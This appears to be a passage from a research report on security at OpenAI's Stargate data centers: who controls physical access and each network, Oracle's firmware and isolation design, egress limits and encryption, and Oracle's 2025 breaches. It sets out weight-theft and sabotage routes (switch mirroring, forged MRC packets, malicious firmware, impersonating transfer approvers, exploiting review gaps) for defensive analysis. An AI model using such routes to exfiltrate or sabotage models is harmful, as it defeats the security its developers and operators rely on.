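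This period may be nearly over at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, whose latest satellite image dates from 27 July 2026, already counts all 824 megawatts of planned IT capacity as current, but the state record for Building 7 gives a planned completion date of 21 December 2026. Crews could still be finishing the building after its first servers start running, or Epoch AI could have counted the capacity too early.

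If Microsoft's adjoining campus shares a gate with Oracle's, people with no business in Oracle's buildings could get through it, and Oracle would have to rely on each building's doors to keep them out. Oracle's rules for choosing a site call for checking the neighbors for "high-threat targets", and a rival's AI data center might count as one. But Oracle had leased its buildings long before Microsoft arrived.

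A lender that took over the buildings after a default would ordinarily get only the landlord's rights under the lease, so Oracle would still decide who enters the data halls. But the lender might replace Crusoe as facility operator, and Oracle would then have to vet new technicians quickly. Appraisers and possible buyers would also want to inspect the buildings. At the Ohio campus, a default by OpenAI would be more serious, because Nvidia or another company could then take over the lease and the tenant's powers.

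The Ohio campus is also next to a former uranium enrichment plant owned by the Department of Energy. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center* places the data center buildings and gas plants on private land beside the federal site. SB Energy requested no permitting help from the department, so the department should have no ordinary right to decide who enters a data hall. But if part of the campus, such as a road or a power line, were on federal land, the department could set the rules there. A repair crew with OpenAI's permission to enter the building could then also need the department's permission to reach it.

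### Whether more companies make a site safer

Splitting the work among several companies gives more people access. If one person in 1,000 would steal model weights given the chance, and one company has 300 people with access to the data halls, the chance that at least one of them would steal the weights is about 26%. With three such companies, it is about 59%. Each extra company in the chain of contracts also makes OpenAI's rules harder to enforce.

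On the other hand, separate companies can check each other. If a theft needed an accomplice at each of two of those companies, the chance that both employed a would-be thief would be about 7%, and the two would still have to find each other. Someone who compares Crusoe's repair record with Oracle's door log can also find a false entry in either one, and should notice if a technician entered a hall when Crusoe had no repair scheduled.

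The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the source of the disagreement. Involving more companies makes a site safer if all of them must approve each person's entry, but less safe if any one of them can let someone in alone. At Abilene, a Crusoe technician probably needs Oracle's approval to enter the data halls under normal conditions, so dividing the work between companies may make the halls somewhat safer. Construction and emergencies are riskier because people enter in a hurry and guards may accept another company's word that someone is allowed in.

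SB Energy's sites should have fewer handoffs and give OpenAI more direct control, but they may also have fewer independent checks. If OpenAI sets the rules, approves the names and runs the servers, an OpenAI insider would face less scrutiny from outside the company. SB Energy's staff could still report something odd or refuse to open a door, but they would be challenging the customer expected to provide almost all of their company's revenue.

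## Who controls the networks

Model weights can be copied out of a data center over a network without anyone entering the data hall, so control of the networks matters as much as control of physical access. A Stargate site has five main networks, which different companies can control. No public document lists who controls each network at Abilene, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

| Network | What it carries | What its controller could see or change | Who probably controls it at Abilene |
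|---|---|---|---|
| GPU fabric | Weights and intermediate results passing between AI chips | Copy weights in transit; corrupt or stop a training job | OpenAI for the routes, Oracle for the switches |
| Storage and service network | Training data, saved copies of models, users' questions and the answers | Copy or block data; change which machines can connect | OpenAI writes the rules, Oracle enforces them |
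| Management network | Commands to start, stop and update servers | Restart servers; replace their built-in software | Oracle |
| Outside links | Traffic to other sites and the internet | See where data goes and how much; block or slow it | Unknown, perhaps Oracle and OpenAI jointly |
| Building-control network | Readings from pumps, fans and breakers, and commands to them | Shut down cooling or power; see when large jobs start | Crusoe, with Lancium for the substations |

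### The GPU fabric

Oracle (2025) calls the fabric at Abilene Zettascale10, a cluster design it announced in October 2025. Zettascale10 uses Acceleron, Oracle's family of networking technology, and can join up to 800,000 Nvidia chips in buildings within a two-kilometer radius. According to Crusoe, all eight Abilene buildings are to share a single fabric. A shared fabric suits very large training jobs, but an intruder who got onto it in one building might also reach chips in the other seven.

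Each server has network cards that connect to several switches at once. Each switch belongs to a separate parallel network, or plane, so data can take another plane if one fails. At Abilene the sending card chooses the route for each packet, which the switches do in an ordinary data center. The card uses a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed with Microsoft and several chip companies. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists Abilene among the sites that use MRC. The card writes a list of switches into each packet's address. Each switch removes its own entry and uses a fixed table to forward the packet to the next switch on the list.

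MRC therefore moves control over routes from the switches to the servers, where OpenAI's software runs. Oracle may have given up more control than this. Oracle's *Introduction* to the network says the company normally supplies both the central software that calculates routes and the software inside the cards, but lets "key customers" write their own. It also says that both kinds of software are based on the MRC specification at Abilene. OpenAI helped design MRC and is the only known user of the site, so it is very likely one of those customers.

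It is less clear who can log in to the switches. Oracle presumably owns them, along with the servers. But OpenAI refers to "our training networks" and reports that "we" had to reboot four switches while training a recent model. OpenAI does not name the site, and "we" could include a partner's staff.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, describes a monitoring program that runs on every server. Together, the copies test every link in the network every millisecond, so OpenAI can find a broken link without waiting for a cloud company to report it. The paper identifies its clusters only by letter, but Cluster A may well be Abilene. It has the same type of Nvidia chip, and its network cards split their capacity into four links, as in Oracle's own example. Some of its switches use Broadcom chips, for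 which the networking company Arista adapted its software, and Oracle names Arista as a partner in deploying MRC.

Whoever administers the switches could still steal the weights, even without choosing the routes, because data center switches can usually copy passing traffic to another port for troubleshooting. MRC makes a single switch less useful for this because a connection typically spreads its packets over 128 to 256 paths. One switch in the upper tier would carry less than 1% of a transfer at any moment. In a four-plane network, a switch in the lower tier, next to the servers, would carry about a quarter of the traffic of each card connected to it. Someone who could reconfigure all the switches at once would not face these limits.

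Someone able to forge MRC packets with valid keys might also sabotage a training run by corrupting data in memory. Every MRC packet contains a memory address and a key, and the receiving card writes the packet's data straight into memory. The attacker could not use MRC to read a chip's memory, because the protocol supports only writing.

### What Oracle's server design keeps from Oracle

Oracle's bare-metal design keeps Oracle's software and administrators out of the customer's operating system, files and memory in normal use. Oracle still controls the hardware, much of the traffic and, at handover, the firmware (the built-in software that starts a server and runs its components). Oracle's documents describe its cloud in general, but OpenAI's contract may differ.

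Nathan Thomas, an Oracle executive, told Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* that the company's largest customers rent bare metal and manage it with their own software. He did not name OpenAI, but the description fits. According to Carne, co-author of an Oracle engineering article, these servers run no code managed by Oracle. Oracle's *Security Overview* makes the customer responsible for the operating system and everything above it. An Oracle administrator therefore has no ordinary login to a server OpenAI is using.

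Oracle still needs to keep customers apart and decide where their traffic can go. It does this on a separate device attached to each server. Oracle calls this device the cloud control computer. When a server sends a packet, the device checks that the source address is genuine, applies the customer's rules and labels the packet with the customer's network. It then forwards the packet to another of the customer's servers, to an Oracle service or to the internet. The customer cannot see the device or log in to it.

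This arrangement helps OpenAI if a hacker takes over one of its servers, because the hacker cannot turn off the network rules from there. But a hacker who stole the credentials for OpenAI's cloud account might be able to change the rules.

The same device puts Oracle in the path of the traffic. Carne writes that it inspects all packets, but Oracle later wrote in an article that it inspects only the headers, which hold addresses and similar information. Oracle writes the device's software, so it could presumably change what the device records. OpenAI can hide the contents by encrypting data before it leaves the server, but Oracle would still see the destination and volume.

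The control computer is probably connected only to the storage and service network. Oracle distinguishes this "front-end" network from the "backend" network that joins the AI chips, and it describes the cards in the GPU fabric as connecting directly to the switches.

The hardware may also vary between buildings. In October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced a card with one part for the customer and another for Oracle, a split that is fixed when the card starts up. AMD expected the version with its chips to launch in early 2026. The first Abilene buildings were already running by then, so they probably use the older, separate device. Oracle has also announced Zettascale10 systems with a newer Nvidia processor for networking and security, which some later buildings might have.

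### The firmware check and the management network

Before handing over a server, Oracle erases its firmware and installs a fresh copy. Carne describes the process in three steps:

1. A security chip called the root of trust starts first. It gets an approved firmware image from Oracle's central systems, verifies it and rewrites the management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that can start, stop and monitor the server.
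2. The management controller erases and rewrites the firmware that starts the main processor.
3. The main processor starts, and Oracle's tools replace the firmware on the network cards, drives and GPUs.

If a step fails, Oracle withholds the server until its security team has investigated. According to its *Secure Compute*, Oracle also repeats the process whenever a server passes from one customer to another.

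Oracle designed the check mainly to protect each customer from the previous one. Carne cites a 2019 demonstration by the security firm Eclypsium at another cloud company. Eclypsium altered the firmware on a rented server, returned the server and later received it again with the alteration still in place. This danger is smaller at Abilene, where the servers were new and OpenAI is the only known user. The check could also remove some firmware tampered with between the factory and the data hall.

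It gives OpenAI much less protection against Oracle itself, because a successful check means that the server has the firmware Oracle approved. If a dishonest employee or an intruder replaced the approved image with a malicious one that passed verification, the same process would install it on server after server. Malicious firmware can be very hard to detect from the operating system.

The management network is therefore probably the most sensitive network Oracle controls. Only Oracle's central systems can reach the root of trust, so Oracle must run at least that part of the network. OpenAI might have limited access to the rest, for example to restart a frozen server.

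Attacking a server that is already training a model would be harder. After the check, the root of trust locks or disconnects parts of the hardware, so an attacker might have to restart the server to change its firmware. OpenAI would notice the server dropping out of the job, but servers fail often in a cluster this size, so one more restart might not look suspicious.

### The building-control network

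The building-control network connects the controllers for pumps, fans and circuit breakers to the screens and software that technicians use. Crusoe probably runs this network at Abilene, since it designed the buildings and its Dallas center monitors this kind of equipment. Lancium presumably has its own controls for managing power, which must exchange some data with Crusoe's.

The network that controls cooling and monitors power should not carry model weights. Someone who controlled it could stop the cooling and force Oracle to shut down the servers, or learn about OpenAI's work from the power readings. Operators start large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the power grid (Araujo et al.). A gradual rise of hundreds of megawatts would be easy to recognize, so Crusoe and Lancium can probably tell when a large job begins.

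The more serious risk is a connection between this network and the others. For example, if an equipment supplier wants remote access to a faulty pump, a careless technician could connect the pump's controller to a network that also reaches the servers.

OpenAI wants some say in these designs. It has advertised for a *Data Center Controls Network Engineer* to write standard designs for building-control networks, including firewalls and remote access, and to set requirements for backups and software updates. OpenAI could impose such standards more easily at Milam County, where the building follows OpenAI's design, than at Abilene, where Crusoe had begun construction before OpenAI could buy directly from Oracle.

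### OpenAI's networking staff

OpenAI sought at least one networking technician to work on site at Abilene five days a week, according to *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*, a job listing it posted in September 2025. The technician would inspect installations, test optical fiber, help with cabling when necessary and work with contractors on the conditions for accepting finished work.

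This would give OpenAI its own check on the cabling, which could reveal unexplained cables as well as badly fitted ones. The advertisement is weaker evidence that OpenAI runs the network day to day, because it calls the campus "partner-operated" and describes handing finished links to "network operations" without specifying whose. The technician would also move on to future OpenAI sites once the campus was running steadily.

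Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Network Operations Engineer, AI Networking*, suggests that OpenAI has a larger role. It describes a team that runs the networks for GPUs, storage and management day to day. The team replaces switches, installs software updates and has someone on call around the clock. It covers the data centers of Industrial Compute, OpenAI's infrastructure group. The group's vice president, Peter Hoeschele, spoke for OpenAI in Oracle's Zettascale10 announcement, so the team plausibly works on Abilene.

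But the advertisement does not mention Abilene, and it lists experience with the kind of routing that OpenAI says it has turned off on its MRC networks. The job may therefore be mostly about other networks or sites. The routing requirement is weak evidence for this, because such requirements are often standard text.

OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to repeatedly audit computing and building-control networks, help respond to incidents, and assess risks from suppliers' hardware and firmware (*Data Center Security Engineer*, 2026). At Abilene, the engineer would need Oracle's cooperation to audit the management network. OpenAI's own monitoring can detect a failed link, but it would not necessarily show that an Oracle administrator had logged in to a management controller.

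### Outside links and a limit on outgoing data

OpenAI is building its own long-distance network. Its job posting *Global Network Infrastructure Lead* (2025) describes a backbone that connects its own data centers, rented space and other companies' clouds. The lead would negotiate for dark fiber, installed optical cable that a customer lights with its own equipment. Another posting, *Network Operations Engineer, Network Activation*, describes an engineer who would bring the new lines into service, partly by guiding technicians at carriers and cloud companies.

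Neither advertisement names Abilene. If OpenAI's lines run there, traffic leaving a server would probably cross equipment that Oracle controls first. OpenAI and Oracle could then each measure how much data leaves the site and slow it down.

Limiting outgoing data can make theft of model weights much slower. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each would have 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits.

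| Outgoing speed | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | About 18.5 days |

At 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy all the weights before most security teams had read the first alarm. At 10 megabits a second, the team would have more than two weeks to notice, but if it reviewed traffic only once a week, the thief could take about 38% of the weights between reviews.

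The limit has to apply to all outside connections combined. If ten separate connections each allowed 10 megabits a second and the thief could use all of them, stealing the weights would take less than two days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve that time but somewhat reduce the model's quality. A limit on outside connections also wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out.

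A tight limit is easiest to keep at a site used only for training. Abilene has also run models for OpenAI's products, so it has to send answers to users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. If each received ten 3,000-byte answers a week (an invented figure), the text would average about 360 megabits a second across all of OpenAI's sites. A thief who could use that much capacity would need only about 12 hours. Images, audio and video need more capacity.

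OpenAI also has to copy finished models from the site where it trains them to the sites that serve users. Someone must therefore be able to lift the limit or open a faster route for an approved transfer, and a thief would try to impersonate that person.

Who sets the limit matters as much as how high it is. If OpenAI alone sets and monitors it, an OpenAI insider with enough authority could raise it without anyone else noticing. If Oracle alone does, OpenAI depends on Oracle's administrators to protect its most valuable data. It would be safer for each company to enforce its own limit on its own equipment. The lower limit would then apply, and a thief would have to get past both limits.

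Oracle's published design could support part of this, because its control computer already enforces customers' rules about where outgoing data can go. Carne does not describe a limit on how fast data can leave, and neither Oracle nor OpenAI has said whether Abilene has such a limit.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption would reduce how much OpenAI has to trust the companies that carry its data. If OpenAI encrypted each saved model before it left the server, and kept the keys away from Oracle, someone copying it from Oracle's storage would get unusable data. Encryption should add little computing work, because a training job saves the model only from time to time.

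Encrypting the GPU fabric is more demanding. A card that sends 800 gigabits a second would have to encrypt 100 gigabytes every second, and the receiving card would have to decrypt the same amount. MRC packets can arrive out of order, so the receiver would need to decrypt each one separately. Special hardware can do this, but it uses power and may add a small delay. A delay in one transfer can hold up thousands of chips, because they start the next step only after the slowest transfer finishes.

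If encryption slowed the work by 1%, OpenAI would lose about $160 million worth of computing a year. This estimate assumes that 1.2 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $16 billion a year, based on the reported price of OpenAI's 4.5-gigawatt contract with Oracle. The loss could be much lower, because Oracle advertises encryption at full speed on its newer cards, though its announcement does not say whether this covers the GPU fabric or whether Abilene uses it.

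Encrypting the network also does not protect weights while the chips are using them. Confidential computing is designed to do this by isolating the data a processor is working on, so that even an administrator who controls the machine cannot read it. The processor also produces a signed report on its firmware and settings, and OpenAI could refuse to send decryption keys to a server whose report looked wrong. This would address much of the risk from malicious firmware, although OpenAI would have to trust Nvidia's hardware and signing keys instead.

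There is no public sign that OpenAI uses confidential computing at Abilene. Neither OpenAI's article on MRC nor Oracle's introduction to the Abilene network mentions it. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use it, because both articles are about speed and reliability, and a company might keep its defenses secret. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the weights are safe from whoever operates the servers.

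### Nvidia's network at PORTS-Pike

Nvidia will supply the networking as well as the chips at PORTS-Pike, the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* also lists "infrastructure software" among the things Nvidia will supply, and says that OpenAI will "build and operate" the AI factory there, which is Nvidia's term for a data center that trains and runs AI models. Since SB Energy is to run the building, Nvidia's statement probably refers to the computers, and it is the clearest evidence so far that OpenAI will be the compute operator.

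OpenAI would then probably control the GPU fabric, the storage network and the management network at PORTS-Pike. Oracle's control computer and firmware check would presumably be absent, so OpenAI would have to provide its own versions of those protections. OpenAI would no longer have to trust Oracle's administrators, but an OpenAI insider might be able to change both the servers and the network rules that apply to them.

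Supplying a network does not normally give a company control over it. Nvidia has no announced role in running the network at PORTS-Pike, and it is unknown whether its engineers will have remote access for support. But Nvidia will write much of the software inside the chips, network cards and switches, so a flaw or a malicious update could affect all three. Abilene also relies heavily on Nvidia, although Arista's part in the network there suggests a wider mix of equipment.

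The building-control network may be harder to keep separate. Plant Services reports that Nvidia's design will "integrate facilities, hardware and software". That could mean, for instance, that pumps speed up when the chips are about to start a large job. SB Energy's cooling controls would then need data from OpenAI's servers. A device that passes data only one way could deliver it without letting SB Energy's technicians, or anyone who had broken into their network, send commands to the servers.

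## Oracle's 2025 cloud breach and what Oracle said about it

At Abilene, OpenAI has to rely on what Oracle tells it about systems it cannot inspect. Other Oracle customers were in the same position in 2025, when a hacker stole login records from servers Oracle ran. Oracle first denied any breach of "Oracle Cloud". In April it told customers that a hacker had reached two "obsolete servers", but maintained that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the cloud that runs Abilene, was untouched.

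Two other thefts of data from the same year are easy to confuse with this one.

| | Cloud login breach | Oracle Health breach | E-Business Suite campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the computers | Oracle | Oracle Health, on servers inherited from Cerner | Mostly Oracle's customers |
| What the attackers took | User names, email addresses, scrambled passwords and reportedly key files | Medical records and Social Security numbers | Personal data, much of it about customers' employees |
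| Reported start | January 2025 | 22 January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Attacker | "rose87168" | "Andrew" | The CL0P group, according to a lawsuit |

### From the intrusion to the letter

The account of the earliest events comes from one unnamed source, who told the security company CybelAngel that Oracle had determined an intruder was in a shared login service as early as January 2025. SecurityWeek quotes CybelAngel as saying that Oracle learned of a possible breach in late February and removed the intruder within days, around the time of a first ransom demand in early March. The demand was for $20 million, according to the CybelAngel text in Security Boulevard's *Oracle Hack* (2025).

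The breach became public on 20 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*, when someone using the name "rose87168" offered about six million records for sale on a cybercrime forum. The seller claimed they belonged to more than 140,000 Oracle Cloud tenants, or customer accounts. That is only about 43 records per tenant, which suggests lists of users rather than the files customers kept in the cloud.

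"There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud," Oracle said in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Oracle privately notifies Cloud data breach to customers*. The company added that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud and that none of its cloud customers had "experienced a breach or lost any data".

Evidence against the denial appeared within days. Techzine's *Hack or no hack?* reports that CloudSEK, a security company that began investigating on 21 March, said it had "conclusive evidence" for the hacker's claims, including real customer data. BleepingComputer, a security news site, then reported that several companies had confirmed their entries in the hacker's samples were genuine. Vumetric's *Oracle customers confirm data stolen in alleged cloud breach is valid* (2025) dates that report to 26 March.

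Alon Gal, technology chief at another security company, Hudson Rock, separately obtained 10,000 records from the hacker and asked the company's customers about the entries that concerned them. Three had confirmed the data by the time Techzine's *Oracle hack* appeared. Both samples came from the hacker, but the companies that confirmed the data had no obvious reason to help the hacker, so their confirmations are good evidence that it was real.

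By 2 April Oracle had begun telling customers privately that old login credentials had been stolen, according to a Bloomberg report based on two people familiar with the matter and relayed in Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. Oracle also told some customers that the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who followed the case closely, heard from customers that Oracle was giving these notices only verbally.

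Oracle followed with a written notice on 7 April. The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner* (2026), which also covers the cloud breach, quotes the main passages. Oracle stated "unequivocally" that OCI had not experienced a security breach and that nobody had viewed or stolen OCI customers' data. It acknowledged that a hacker "did access and publish user names from two obsolete servers", which it said had never been part of OCI. CSO Online's *Oracle admits breach of ‘obsolete servers,’ denies main cloud platform affected* reports that Oracle itself forwarded the notice to the publication, so the notice is genuine.

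Two American authorities responded without confirming the hacker's claims. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms, emailed firms whose domain names appeared in the hacker's post, according to its *Cybersecurity Alert*. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published guidance on 16 April about possible unauthorized access to "a legacy Oracle cloud environment". CISA called the scope and impact "unconfirmed" but advised organizations to reset the passwords of affected users, look for credentials stored in their code and watch for unusual logins.

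### Whether "Oracle Cloud" includes Oracle Cloud Classic

Oracle has run two generations of cloud, the second of which is OCI. It renamed the first generation Oracle Cloud Classic, and Beaumont argues that the stolen records came from there. He considers Oracle's denial a play on words because Classic was still a cloud service that Oracle managed. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, quotes him accusing Oracle of trying to "wordsmith statements around Oracle Cloud" to avoid responsibility.

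Oracle's defense depends on how it defines "Oracle Cloud," which it treated in the April letter as another name for OCI. On that definition, the March denial was literally true if the hacker reached only older servers. The older servers also differ technically from OCI, so a break-in at one does not imply a break-in at the other.

But the March statement, as Security Affairs quotes it, did not include the definition. CloudSEK traced the leak to a login address ending in "oraclecloud.com", so companies whose employees had logged in there would naturally have thought the denial applied to them. The address does not prove that the hacker reached OCI, because old and new services can share a domain.

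Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies breach of cloud* reported after the letter that Oracle had not said whether the two servers belonged to Classic or to some other platform. Oracle's statement that they were "never part of OCI" could be true in either case.

Beaumont is probably right that the denial was misleading, since Oracle gave customers of its older services no hint of a break-in. The evidence that the hacker breached OCI itself is much weaker. The main reason for doubt is that CybelAngel describes the login service as "shared" without explaining which systems shared it. If OCI customers also used that service, the theft could have exposed some of their credentials without anyone entering an OCI server.

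### Whether the servers had been idle since 2017

Oracle privately told some customers that the hacker had broken into a legacy environment last used in 2017, according to Techzine. If that is correct, the stolen passwords were about eight years old and most were probably useless.

BleepingComputer reported receiving records from late 2024, and the hacker claimed to have information from 2025 as well. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* also contrasts the word "obsolete" with the recent information in the leak.

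The customers' confirmations do not show that the records were recent, because an employee who joined a company in 2016 may well have had the same name and email address in 2025. A record for someone hired in 2023 would be much harder for Oracle to explain. The hacker also had a motive to make the data look fresh, because old credentials sell for less.

Both sides could be partly right. Customers may have stopped running programs in the old environment in 2017 while its login server kept receiving updated lists of users. "Last used in 2017" would then be true of the computers customers rented but not of the server the hacker broke into. Automatic copying could also have given old accounts new dates.

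The server was still online and held customers' login records in 2025. Oracle took it offline after the hacker's claims, according to Security Affairs. Some part of the system was most likely in use after 2017, though perhaps only by other machines. Beaumont asked why anyone could reach obsolete servers with data on them, and Oracle has not publicly answered.

### Whether the passwords were usable

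Oracle wrote in its letter that the hacker "did not expose usable passwords" because the passwords were either encrypted or hashed. Anyone with the right key can turn an encrypted password back into the original. A hashed password has no key, so a thief has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Software can find a password such as "Summer2017" very quickly this way, but a long random one may take years.

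The hacker's claims about whether the passwords could be cracked seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Denies Cloud Breach After Hacker Offers to Sell Data* reports that the seller admitted to being unable to crack them. ITPro's *Oracle breach claims spark war of words with security researchers* quotes the same person as saying that the encrypted passwords "can be decrypted with the available files" and that the hashed ones "can be cracked". The statements ITPro quotes were part of a sales pitch, though perhaps the seller also believed that a more skilled buyer could do it.

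The "available files" are the most worrying part. The hacker advertised Java key stores, which hold cryptographic keys and certificates. If one of them contained the key to the encrypted passwords, encryption would not have protected those passwords. Security Affairs also lists "passkeys" among the data in Oracle's private notices. Oracle mentioned neither passkeys nor key files in the letter, and what the stolen keys could open is not publicly known.

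Oracle then wrote that the hacker was "therefore" unable to reach any customer's environment or data. That does not quite follow, because scrambled passwords only make a break-in harder. Login records and similar evidence would be needed to show that none took place. Oracle may have checked such records, but it did not say so in the letter.

CISA was concerned about passwords that people had reused elsewhere or that programmers had written into scripts, where they can stay valid for years. Its guidance also mentions authentication tokens and encryption keys. CISA was describing the kinds of credentials that can cause harm in general, although the HIPAA Journal treats this as a list of what the hacker took.

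Some of the hashed passwords were probably weak enough to crack, but there is no well-known case of an intruder using credentials from this theft to enter a customer's systems.

### How the intruder got in

According to CybelAngel's source, the intruder used a 2020 Java flaw to install malicious software and copy data from a login database. CloudSEK found that the server had been running an outdated version of Oracle's login software. The hacker claimed to have used a flaw in that software, one with a 2021 catalog number. An intruder can use more than one flaw, so these accounts may describe different parts of one attack.

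The accounts also differ on timing. CybelAngel's source said the intruder was in the system by January. At the end of March, The HIPAA Journal reported the hacker's claim that the break-in had happened about a month earlier, in late February or early March.

Oracle has not published its own explanation. In both accounts, the flaw had been known for years and was in Oracle's own software, since Oracle also owns Java. If either is right, Oracle had failed to install its own updates on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. This would fit the description of the servers as obsolete, because companies often stop updating machines they plan to retire.

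### What Oracle's contract terms require

In the 14 August 2025 version of its standard Data Processing Agreement, Oracle (2025) promises to notify customers of a "confirmed Information Breach without undue delay but at the latest within 24 hours". That version is four months newer than the letter, so the deadline in force that spring may have been different. The breach clause already covered a broad range of data by then, because Oracle (2023) had extended it in January 2023 to "Your Content", meaning customers' data as defined in their service contracts.

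Whether Oracle had to notify its customers depends on what counts as a breach. Its Services Privacy Policy describes "a breach of security leading to" the loss, alteration, unauthorized disclosure of, or unauthorized access to personal information that Oracle handles for customers. Oracle's duty to notify them begins when it "becomes aware and determines" that an incident fits that description.

The stolen data probably qualified as personal information under the Data Processing Agreement, which lists names, email addresses and passwords as examples. Customers confirmed that the samples contained their users' names and email addresses. Oracle could reply that the records came from a retired system and no longer belonged to any service under contract, but it would then have to explain why it still had them.

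The timing is harder to judge because the 24 hours run from when Oracle confirmed the breach, not from the break-in or the first suspicion, and Oracle has not published that date. If Oracle confirmed the breach by early March, when CybelAngel's source says Oracle removed the intruder, customers waited about four weeks for the notices that Bloomberg reported on 2 April. If Oracle was still investigating at the end of March, it could have met the deadline.

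Oracle's denial makes the second possibility less likely. By 26 March at the latest, Oracle had stated that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud. If it said this because it had traced them to its older servers, it already knew about a breach and had at most 24 hours to notify the customers affected. If it had not traced them, it had little basis for such a definite statement. But Oracle could have compared the samples with OCI's accounts and found no match, without learning where the records came from. It may also have told some customers before the news came out.

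The agreement's breach clause requires Oracle to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, as the information becomes available. Where possible, Oracle must also give the types of data and the approximate number of people affected. The clause does not itself require written notice. The published passages of the letter cover the types of data but don't include the number of people affected or any dates.

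Oracle writes in its *Information Security Incident Response* that it does not share information about suspected incidents or its incident history externally, so customers should not expect to hear about an investigation while it is still going on. The policy does not cover outages or physical security events.

### The Oracle Health breach

Oracle Health, which sells medical record systems to hospitals, was called Cerner until Oracle bought it in 2022 for about $28 billion. In January 2025 a hacker used stolen credentials to enter two old Cerner servers whose contents Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud. Someone called "Andrew" later demanded millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from hospitals.

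This break-in and the cloud login breach both reportedly began in January 2025 and both involved old servers, but no public evidence connects them. The names the hackers used, the servers and the kind of data were all different.

The Oracle Health breach did far more harm to the public. The stolen records included diagnoses, test results, medical images and Social Security numbers. By August 2025, notices to state officials covered at least 14,485 people. In October 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*, reported a total of nearly 20 million. Landi (2026), in *Oracle Health data breach in 2025 compromised data of 20M people*, credits that figure to Bloomberg, which relied on information from the Texas attorney general. The HIPAA Journal's separate counts for Texas, Oregon, South Carolina and Washington add up to about 5.3 million, so a national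 total near 20 million is plausible.

In its first letters to hospitals, Oracle said it discovered this breach on 20 February 2025, but its later breach notice gives the date as 7 March. Oregon's attorney general lists the breach as lasting until 1 April, more than three weeks after the later date. The hacker could still have had access after Oracle knew about the problem, or 1 April could be an administrative date.

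Federal health privacy rules gave Oracle 60 days from discovery to tell the hospitals, and it told at least some of them in March, but they waited much longer for the details they needed. AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident* describes a first notice in March and further information from Oracle only on 31 October. Two other hospital groups received their lists of affected patients in November. According to AdventHealth, investigators had asked everyone involved to hold off on notifying patients, so Oracle was not solely responsible for the delay.

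Oracle's first letters to hospitals about the breach were not on company letterhead, and Oracle told the hospitals to contact its security chief by phone, not email. It offered to pay for credit monitoring and to help identify the affected patients, but it left each hospital to decide whether the law required notifying patients and to send any notices.

### The E-Business Suite campaign

E-Business Suite is Oracle software for finance, purchasing and personnel records. Many customers install it on their own computers. In 2025, attackers used weaknesses in the software to steal data from many of these customers. That autumn, they demanded money to keep the data private. MLex's *Oracle, Estee Lauder hit with data breach negligence suit following cyberattack* (2026) summarizes a complaint that blames the Russian criminal group CL0P.

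Oracle was involved mainly as the software's maker. It had to find the flaw and release a fix, and customers who ran the software themselves had to install it. The thefts are therefore weak evidence of how well Oracle protects the servers it operates.

The main dispute is over how quickly Oracle acted. One complaint described in Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025) alleges that Oracle did not properly address a July attack until October, and that a failed fix allowed more breaches in August and September. The plaintiffs also accuse Oracle and some of its customers of "a strategy of silence". No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

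### The lawsuits

Little of the litigation concerns the cloud login breach. The main exception is a class action that a Florida man, Michael Toikach, brought in Texas in spring 2025. Jones, also of The Register, reports that it covers both that breach and the one at Oracle Health. One of its central claims is that Oracle broke a Texas law by failing to notify victims within 60 days of learning of a breach. That claim looks premature, because Oracle discovered the Oracle Health breach on 20 February, according to the complaint, and the HIPAA Journal described the suit on 3 April, only 42 days later.

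The Oracle Health cases have gone further. In June 2026, Judge Beth Phillips of the federal court for western Missouri refused to dismiss a negligence claim, according to Rankiteo's *Oracle Health Stuck With Negligence Claim From Data Breach Suit*. She found it plausible that Oracle had a duty to protect patients' information and failed to meet it. At that stage a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Oracle can still contest them.

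The largest group of suits, the "Oracle Corporation Data Breach litigation", concerns E-Business Suite, although its name suggests Oracle's cloud. Patricia Eagan, a consultant, filed the first of these suits on 10 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s July Data Breach Exposed Customers’ Data, Suit Says* (2025). Dozens more followed, and Oracle did not oppose combining them, as Hoodline's *Austin Legal Brawl* (2025) reported. A January 2026 order consolidated 34 of them for pretrial work, according to *Lynn Toops Named to Leadership in Oracle Data Breach Class Action*, a notice from Cohen & Malad, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

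Oracle's customers have also faced claims. In November 2025, Dartmouth College warned people that the E-Business Suite attack might have exposed their information. It later agreed to a $750,000 settlement. *Dartmouth Oracle Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026) estimates that people will receive about $75 each, or up to $5,000 if they have documented losses. The court scheduled a final approval hearing for 5 November 2026.

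No court or regulator appears to have published findings on the cloud login breach. The evidence has changed little since April 2025, with Oracle's letter on one side and the work of journalists and security companies on the other.

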